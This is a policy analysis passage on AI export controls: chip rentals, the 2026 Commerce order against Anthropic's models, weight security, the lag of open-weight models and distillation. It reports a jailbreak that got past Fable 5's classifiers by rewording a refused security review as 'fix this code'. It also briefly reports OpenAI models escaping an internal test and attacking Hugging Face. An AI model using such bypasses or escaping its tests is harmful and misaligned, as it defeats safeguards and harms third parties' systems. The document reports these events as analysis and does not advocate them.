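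Evasion is the most serious practical objection. Sellers need a licence for a rental only if they have "knowledge" of it, and a Chinese customer can hide behind a local company with nominee owners. The Megaspeed case suggests that enforcement is slow even against a large firm, since about two years passed between the start of the investigation and the first public charges tying the company to diversion. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, despite the controls on physical shipments.

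Supporters can reply that smuggling on this scale is expensive and that the controls still deny Chinese developers the far larger number of chips they could otherwise buy openly. Renting is also easier to police than smuggling in one respect, because a rented cluster stays in a known building whose owner needs spare parts, software updates and more chips, while a smuggled server disappears into another jurisdiction. The due diligence duty gives the owner a reason to question a customer who wants a thousand processors for a year. The rule is only weeks old, so it is not yet known whether owners will do this.

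Some of the burden falls on friendly countries. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor needs an American licence for its chips, while an American competitor building there may not. Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries can reasonably see that as industrial policy as much as security. The rule is narrower than the Diffusion Rule, which would have set up licensing tiers for the whole world, and it still allows licensed exports. But a government that resents the controls has less reason to help enforce them, and American agents need that help. They inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's cooperation, and Singapore has agreed to keep discussing the case with Washington.

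Foreign buyers also have alternatives, as they did with encryption. A ministry that cannot get American weights or chips can download a Chinese open-weight model that is only months behind, and rivals can train on an American model's answers. The comparison with encryption is limited, though, because nobody can train a leading model alone the way Zimmermann could write PGP. Export controls should therefore delay a rival more when the hard step depends on physical goods, which is also why chips have been the more durable target.

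Advocates of treaties have a different complaint, that licensing places no obligations on China and gives it nothing in return. The Chinese government breaks no promise by evading American law, and it has no duty to declare its chips. Supporters of export control regard this as a strength, because Washington can act without Beijing's agreement and could later trade some of the restrictions for inspections. But concern about relations with China may also have delayed a restriction. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, ABC News reports. BIS (2026) disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule.

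Other countries have little reason to rely on a control that one official can delay for a trade truce and the next administration can drop within months. A treaty can lapse too, as New START did, but its parties at least know when it expires.

### What licences reveal

Export controls produce a lot of information. A licence application identifies the buyer, the chips and their intended use. Investigators can demand sales records, as they did from Nvidia, and visit the site where the chips are supposed to be. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company using one of the licence exemptions had to tell BIS how powerful the buyer's finished cluster would be and whether outsiders would use it through the cloud.

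One surviving provision resembles nuclear accountancy. It lets manufacturers send chips abroad for production or storage without a separate licence if they record how many items enter and leave each facility and update these records at least every six months. A Senate bill would go further and ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips to keep them from reaching unauthorised places.

A chip register could use such records, but collecting them is not treaty verification, because there is no agreement with China to verify. The records concern whether private companies obey American law. The US government alone owns them and decides what to publish. It waited 17 months to release details of its June 2025 visit to Megaspeed, and then gave only an outline.

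Two governments can also investigate the same company without producing a finding that anyone else could use. The Straits Times reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that the former Megaspeed executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, though they warned her for giving inaccurate information and are still investigating the company. American prosecutors were asking a different question under a different law. Treaty inspectors would check one set of obligations that both sides had agreed to beforehand.

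The largest gap in export licensing data is inside the United States. An American developer needs no export licence to install 100,000 chips in Texas, so the licensing system collects no information about many of the world's largest training clusters. It also doesn't cover Huawei chips that a Chinese company makes and uses in China. If the American and Chinese governments agreed to cap training runs, American export files could help to trace Nvidia chips in third countries, but China could not use them to check whether American laboratories were respecting the cap.

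## Is answering a foreign user's query an export?

Until June 2026, the US government had never used export law to stop foreigners from using an AI model that stays on American servers. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was legal.

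### From the jailbreak to the truce

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 is for general use, and its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only a small group of organisations could use it for defensive security work.

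The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how their prompts got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The think tank CEPA reports that Fable 5 refused to review flawed code for security problems, so the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead.

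Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The administration and Anthropic also disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic says the government gave it a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

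The letter to Anthropic required a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located" (News Times, 2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

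Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider can often guess a user's country from the IP address, but the order also covered people such as a Canadian student in Boston, whose connection looks like any other Bostonian's.

The severity of the flaw is still disputed. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, sided with the government and said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

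Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The order still covered Fable 5, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

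On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to the company's own statement, it had trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised government testers early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research.

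None of these commitments concerns nationality. The government used its power over exports to get concessions on how an American company tests and releases its models at home. Ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary pre-release testing and disclaimed any licensing regime. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that path.

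Commerce can reinstate the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the department set no criteria for reinstating them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm represented a customer suing over the order, so it is not neutral, but its description of the terms fits the other accounts. By September relations had improved. "They've done what we asked," Lutnick said of Anthropic in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

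### The two provisions

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the second power before.

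Neither fits the order well. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But the military intelligence provision concerns named countries, and the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown calls that scope unprecedented.

The section of the Act that contains the emerging technology provision also requires an interagency and public notice process. In an 18 June letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that process. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters do not need one.

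Even if the department had followed every step, both provisions apply only if something is exported. The regulations cover items sent abroad and also deemed exports. A deemed export requires a "release" of controlled technology or source code, so the case depends on whether a company releases a model when it answers a question.

### Why an answer may not be a release

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not an export. A Fable user types a prompt and gets text back without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access alone is not enough. BIS's older opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion, as does the Remote Access Security Act, which would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had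 power over remote access.

The essay also compares chatbot access with ordinary software, which exists as source code that programmers write and read, and as object code that a computer runs. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source from it. A chatbot user has even less to work with, because the program runs on someone else's machine and the user sees only its output.

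Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories systematically queried its models to extract their abilities. If enough answers can transfer a capability abroad, the government could argue that supplying them amounts to releasing the model. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the regulations do not treat object code as a release just because someone might laboriously reverse engineer it.

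That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the regulations contain an explicit exception for object code and none for AI models. But distillation takes a great many answers, so it would be a much better reason to limit bulk querying than to stop a Danish accountant from asking about a spreadsheet.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers a control on the weights alone. This would fit export law best, because the weights are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so the control would instead affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

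### When the answer itself is controlled

Another theory is that the export is the model's output, so it doesn't matter whether the model itself has been released. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and an AI model can write such information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the information's origin makes no legal difference. A design for a missile guidance system is just as sensitive in a chat window as in a leaked document, and the user has clearly received it.

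The article describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert on the separate export rules for weapons. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model gave information that would probably be controlled in at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check the information, so the result shows that the legal problem exists but gives little indication of how useful the answers would be to a foreign army.

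On this theory the developer is the exporter, because it decides whom to serve. Civil liability is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model. Published information is exempt, so an answer repeated from a textbook would be too. But an answer written for one person is not automatically "published", and a model can combine scattered facts into something no textbook contains.

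Applying the rules to billions of answers would be very hard. The same information might go freely to a Canadian in Canada, require a licence for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, while the model has seconds and only the user's word for who is asking.

This is the government's most promising argument, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. His letter named the models but did not mention any particular kind of answer or identify the controlled items that the models' information would help to make or use. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to justify a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

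### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Its platform depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside.

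Legion argued that no statute authorised the order. The law behind most American economic sanctions reaches further than export law, and the Treasury has already used it to ban some cloud services for Russia. But the sanctions law protects "informational materials" such as books and films, and Legion claimed this protection covered Fable. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to have clearly authorised any agency decision of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, that doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

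Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the judge did not rule on whether answering a foreigner's query is an export. A court could still settle the question, but only if Commerce issues another order and somebody challenges it. A company that needs the department's goodwill has good reason to negotiate instead, as Anthropic did.

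BIS could also publish a control category. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, which would at least let developers know which abilities bring a model under control. But a category defines only the item, not what counts as exporting it. The Diffusion Rule's category for model weights, for example, came with terms that did not restrict API access. To control API access, BIS would also have to write a rule declaring that access is an export, and a court might reject that rule. The November 2026 rule on rented chips makes no such declaration, because it licenses the supply of hardware to data centres.

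A statute would be the most secure answer. The Remote Access Security Act, if the Senate passed it, would give BIS power over remote use of controlled items, though BIS would still have to establish that a given model was a controlled item. Rasser wants Congress to go further and create an agency to test claims about dangerous models. The agency could complete an emergency review in 72 hours and then order temporary restrictions, which would lapse unless it issued a written finding within 30 days. The government would have to prove its case, and courts could review the result. Under such a law, the June dispute might have ended with a patch to Fable 5's safeguards and closer monitoring.

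### How other governments responded

American allies lost access along with everyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the models when they became unavailable. Health care, power and water organisations in more than 15 countries had been using an earlier version of Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

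Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said of the order, "Nobody has done anything wrong," but added that Canada would be at fault if it failed to diversify its suppliers (Gillies and Ma 2026: *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The European Commission accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns, but its spokesman said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi 2026: *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

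G7 leaders met in France a few days after the order. Newsday (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that advanced models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He asked the United States not to keep the best AI for itself and promised more money for French AI in case it did. Diplomats told Reuters that several delegations had talked with Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to the models.

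*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British think tank RUSI, reports that the meeting was inconclusive. The "trusted partners" Lutnick cleared in his letter nine days later were American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for its foreign partners when the controls ended.

Governments outside the American alliance had less to lose, and some had an alternative. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Fortune (2026) that the cutoff was "a great move for China", whose drive to do without American technology picked up after Washington restricted chip sales in 2022. RUSI expects developing countries to rely more on open-weight models, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Those arrangements predate the June order, so they show where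 a worried government could turn but not that the order drove any government there. The European Commission had also announced its plans for home-grown AI before the order. The order did give officials an actual case of a risk they had been describing in theory.

### Access as a treaty benefit

A government cannot take back a model file it has sent to another country, but it can end API access within hours. That makes access look like a useful incentive in a treaty. A state that accepted limits on its own training runs, and let inspectors check them, could use the best foreign models for medicine, research and cyber defence. If inspectors caught it cheating, the supplier could cut off its access.

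The state receiving access would also notice that it can be cut off. The people cut off in June included allies who had broken no agreement, and the dispute was between the American government and an American company. Those allies had no notice and nobody to appeal to. A foreign ministry deciding whether to admit inspectors to its data centres would have to consider that the access offered as a reward might be withdrawn for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

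The June order was also too broad to serve as a treaty sanction, which should fall on the violator alone. The list attached to the 26 June letter was more practical, because a provider can check whether a customer is a named hospital or ministry much more easily than it can check every user's passport. A treaty could use such lists, with each government nominating the organisations to be given access. Individuals and small companies would probably be left out.

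The leverage from threatening a cutoff depends on what else the recipient can use. For a tax office, switching to the best open-weight model, which is about three months behind, would be a nuisance. It could be much worse for an agency defending a power grid against attackers who still had the newer model.

Suppliers could make access more dependable by promising a notice period, publishing the grounds for a cutoff, or letting an arbitrator decide whether the recipient had broken the treaty. Each of these would also slow the supplier's response to a real violation. The firmest guarantee would be a copy of the weights in the recipient's own country, perhaps sealed, to be opened only if the supplier ended access without cause. But the recipient could break the seal, and the supplier would then have no more control over that copy than over any other model file held by someone else.

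## Can model files be kept from spreading?

Export licences for a model and threats to cut off API access work only while the weights stay where the developer put them. The weights can get out if somebody steals them or the developer publishes them. So far, publication has spread far more capability than any known theft.

### Guarding the weights

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about how developers could protect their models' weights. It focused on the weights because anyone who steals them gets the benefit of all the chips, data and research that went into training. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimates that running a leading model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.

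Developers can encrypt the weights on disk and in transit, and use confidential computing to protect them while the model is running. They can also reduce the number of people and machines with access to the file. Most employees need only the model's answers, so a developer can give them an interface that runs the model but does not let them copy it. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes weights still stored on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expects companies to increasingly keep them inside data centres.

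Limits on the rate of outbound data help too. At one megabit per second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about three months, giving the security team that long to notice the transfer.

A RAND study set out five security levels, defined by the attackers each should withstand: amateurs at level 1, criminal syndicates and disloyal employees at level 3, and, at level 5, a leading state that has made the developer a top-priority target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, lists 38 distinct kinds of attack that a developer has to consider. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first attempt to turn level 5 into a working standard, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

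Companies do not publish the security level they have reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found weight security among the shared elements of 12 companies' policies, but these are commitments, not measurements of actual security. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which is not meant to stop a state. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic calls itself "highly protected" against most attackers, which is consistent with that estimate. The exceptions are presumably the attackers that matter for a treaty.

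The same article considers level 3 appropriate for current models because it should keep criminals from stealing a model and publishing it. Real assurance would require level 5, but the article advises even a safety-minded company not to adopt it alone, partly because less careful rivals would be rushing ahead. This supports the case for a treaty, which could require every developer to adopt level 5 at the same time.

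Less is known about Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index* urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, along with the French company Mistral, to publish full safety frameworks, because none had done so. These companies give away the weights of many of their models, so theft matters less to them now, but it would matter a great deal under a treaty that banned such releases.

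### Known losses

RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and perhaps a second, a Mistral model in 2024. Both developers had already given copies to people outside the company, which suggests that placing a sealed copy of a model in a partner's country would also risk a leak.

Other known breaches did not expose model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported 2023 breach in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned private details of its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group gained use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of the model's limited release, but did not get the model file.

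A criminal who stole a model might publish or try to sell it, but an intelligence service would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. The small number of publicly known cases is therefore weak evidence that the defences work against states.

Even perfect protection of a model file would not protect the methods used to develop it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these methods are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and that some can leak in a brief conversation. A rival with enough chips could use the methods to train a comparable model.

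### What publication does to a treaty

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up its means of controlling the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. Users can remove the safeguards that remain. RAND notes that there is also no value in guarding particular copies of a public file.

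A treaty that limits development would have to accept any models developers had published before it took effect. The best open-weight model would set a minimum capability available to every country, including those that refused to sign. Inspectors would at least not need to track who holds the published files, since anyone can download them.

That minimum can also rise without a new model. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 much further, and K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent of the tasks on the company's hacking test, up from 33 per cent for K3. K3's weights had been public since July, so anyone else with enough chips, data and skill could have started from the same file. A treaty would have to cover further training of existing models as well as the creation of new ones. If a party published a forbidden model, the others could punish that party but could not undo the release.

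### How far behind the open models are

How long keeping a model closed makes much difference depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka measures this lag by counting back from the release of an open model's weights to the day a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates from Epoch's own index. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests, eight of which keep their questions private.

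Two other measurements cover only hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely. Barry used Epoch AI's hacking index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |
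| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3, its successor | 6 to 7 months |

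The lag seems to be longer for hacking than for general ability, and longer on questions that developers could not have seen. It also grows between releases, as it did in November, when no open model overtook Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka found that several leading open models released since 2024 were already roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

It is less clear whether the gap is narrowing. AISI had measured a hacking gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so its figure for GLM-5.2 suggests that open models were catching up. Epoch AI's average gap for general ability, however, grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

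A treaty that froze the leading closed developers but left out the open ones would probably lose its effect within a year, because the open developers would reach the frozen level and publish their models.

### What Moonshot and Z.ai did before publishing

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights on 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company filtered both the model's training text and its practice environments, while keeping general coding skills. It said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

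The scores come from Moonshot's test of how well models exploit real software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. It also kept the model's score below that of DeepSeek's rival open model, so Moonshot met its stated aim on this test. But the released model still solves well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Filtering has an advantage over monitoring and account bans because its effect travels with the file. However, anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, which may undo that effect.

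Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company held back the model's weights for two weeks of safety testing and gave selected security partners early access, then published the weights.

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of similar abilities. The restriction gave defenders a little under five months before anyone could download a model with comparable skills. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders Anthropic chose found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during that time. In the paper's simulated tests, GLM-5.3's safeguards failed between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while those on Claude models held. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes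 with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

### The case for open release

Supporters value open weights first because nobody can take them away. Raffi Krikorian, who introduces Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), gives the example of a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. East African farmers can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf on a phone with no signal. Krikorian argues that these users own tools they could never have rented.

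AISI warns about the risks of open models but agrees that they give users something to build on that no provider can change or discontinue, and let them keep their data under their own control. The June cutoff of access to Anthropic's models made that argument much easier to explain to a foreign ministry.

States without a leading developer have mostly shown their position by what they build. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Singapore has built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both countries still need chips to run their models. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, the cost of computing was the most common complaint about open models.

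The Chinese government supports openness in general terms. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for cross-border open-source communities, and the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) celebrated Kimi K3. But AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. If China applied those rules to published weights, they could cover models like GLM-5.3. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons for openness. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Moonshot can keep selling API access and subscriptions after giving the weights away.

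Releasing weights also helps outside scrutiny, since some safety research requires them. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source programmers and small security teams need advanced defences as much as large companies do. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and how Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

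Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of how its training data was put together. A foreign government can study such a model's weights and test it at length and still not know what it was trained on.

### The reply, and an uncomfortable October

Critics answer that attackers adapt faster than their targets. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He objects to publishing particular abilities, so a supporter of open speech models for Māori could agree with him.

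The release of GLM-5.3 tested how much harm publishing a model's weights would do. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his early October argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public sign of harm. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view, but he is nervous about it and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word.

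The disclosures do not settle the argument, because a count of newly found flaws does not show whether attackers or defenders found them, or whether they used open models. It seems that publishing such a model speeds up an existing problem but has not yet caused a collapse. Treaty negotiators would still need to ask whether the same would hold for a model that could help design a biological weapon, where vulnerabilities take much longer to fix.

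Any restriction would have to include China. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open models built in China. An American ban on publication would not have applied to them.

### How long a closed model stays closed

Theft and catching up work on different timescales. Suppose thieves have a 10 per cent chance of taking a particular model's weights in any one year. Over the four months before an open model catches up, the chance is about 3 per cent. If a treaty prevented open developers from catching up for five years, the chance would be

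1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 per cent

The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration, because nobody outside the intelligence services can estimate it. But the calculation suggests that a successful treaty would make weight security far more important than it is today, and would make the closed weights more valuable to steal.

Independent teams could provide better evidence on theft by trying to breach developers' defences with a state's resources and reporting the level of security they found. Developers could also report every suspected loss of weights to a body that both sides trusted. To measure how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, testers would need to give both the same unseen tasks over several years, and developers would have to disclose when each closed model first reached its score in private. Testers would also need to know how much of an open model's progress came from training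 on a closed model's answers, since this can be done without access to the closed model's file.

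## How much capability passes through a model's answers?

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure, a competitor can train on the answers the model gives through its API. If those answers were enough to rebuild the original model, API access would amount to a transfer, and a rule that covered only the model file would miss it. Experiments suggest that training on answers transfers a good deal of skill but falls well short of reproducing the whole model.

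### From answers to a new model

The developer starts with a student model that already handles language. It picks a skill the student lacks, such as repairing large programs, writes thousands of tasks that call for it, and sends them to the stronger model, the teacher. It then discards bad answers, for example by running the code, and trains the student on the rest. Training software adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's answer becomes more probable, by reducing

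loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

Here p is the probability the student gave to each token the teacher wrote. With natural logarithms, a token the student gave a 90 per cent chance adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token it gave a 1 per cent chance adds about 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where it differs from the teacher.

Distillation originally used the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than its answers alone. Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that API customers cannot do this because providers do not reveal enough of those probabilities.

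Customers can still try to get the teacher's working, the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much training on this working helps a student with 3 billion parameters. On school-level word problems, the student scored 3 per cent after training on questions and bare answers, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on the working of Gemini, Claude or GPT models. On harder mathematics, the working raised the score only from 11 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent. Providers now often hide the working or show only a summary. Training on summaries helped the student, but less than training on the full working.

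A teacher model can also grade the student model's own attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude this way, and also asked it to write out step by step the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

### What the student gains

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with models of various sizes trained on its output. It uses two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question.

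| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scores well on MATH, but on GPQA it does little better than guessing. Students also have more trouble with tasks unlike their training examples. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a teacher solved 20 of 44 such tasks, while its 8-billion-parameter student solved 9 on one try and 11 on another. The student had trained on only 37 of the teacher's solutions, so it might have done better with more.

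Few experiments separate the teacher's contribution from the benefit of extra practice. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes close. Its student models consult a closed teacher model while practising long tasks, then train on their own attempts, guided by the teacher's advice. The full method scored 59.8 on the paper's main test. A version that learned from the student's own successes instead scored 52.1, so the advice was worth 7.7 points. On two other tests of coding and computer use, the trained students gained between 4 and 10 points without a teacher to consult, though some of that gain came from practice.

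*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that matching the teacher's score doesn't prove a student model has kept everything else the teacher could do. Anthropic thinks students are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. A country that obtained a dangerous capability through distillation might therefore get it without the refusals.

Epoch AI concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, so distillation would narrow that gap but not close it. The savings can be much larger for a developer that wants only one narrow skill.

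The last stage of training can take very little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass over 4 billion tokens, about what Epoch AI says is enough to distil R1, would take 7.7 × 10^20 operations for a 32-billion-parameter student. A single H100 at the speed assumed earlier would finish in about three weeks. A chip register would not reveal a run this small, although it might have revealed the much larger run that originally produced the student.

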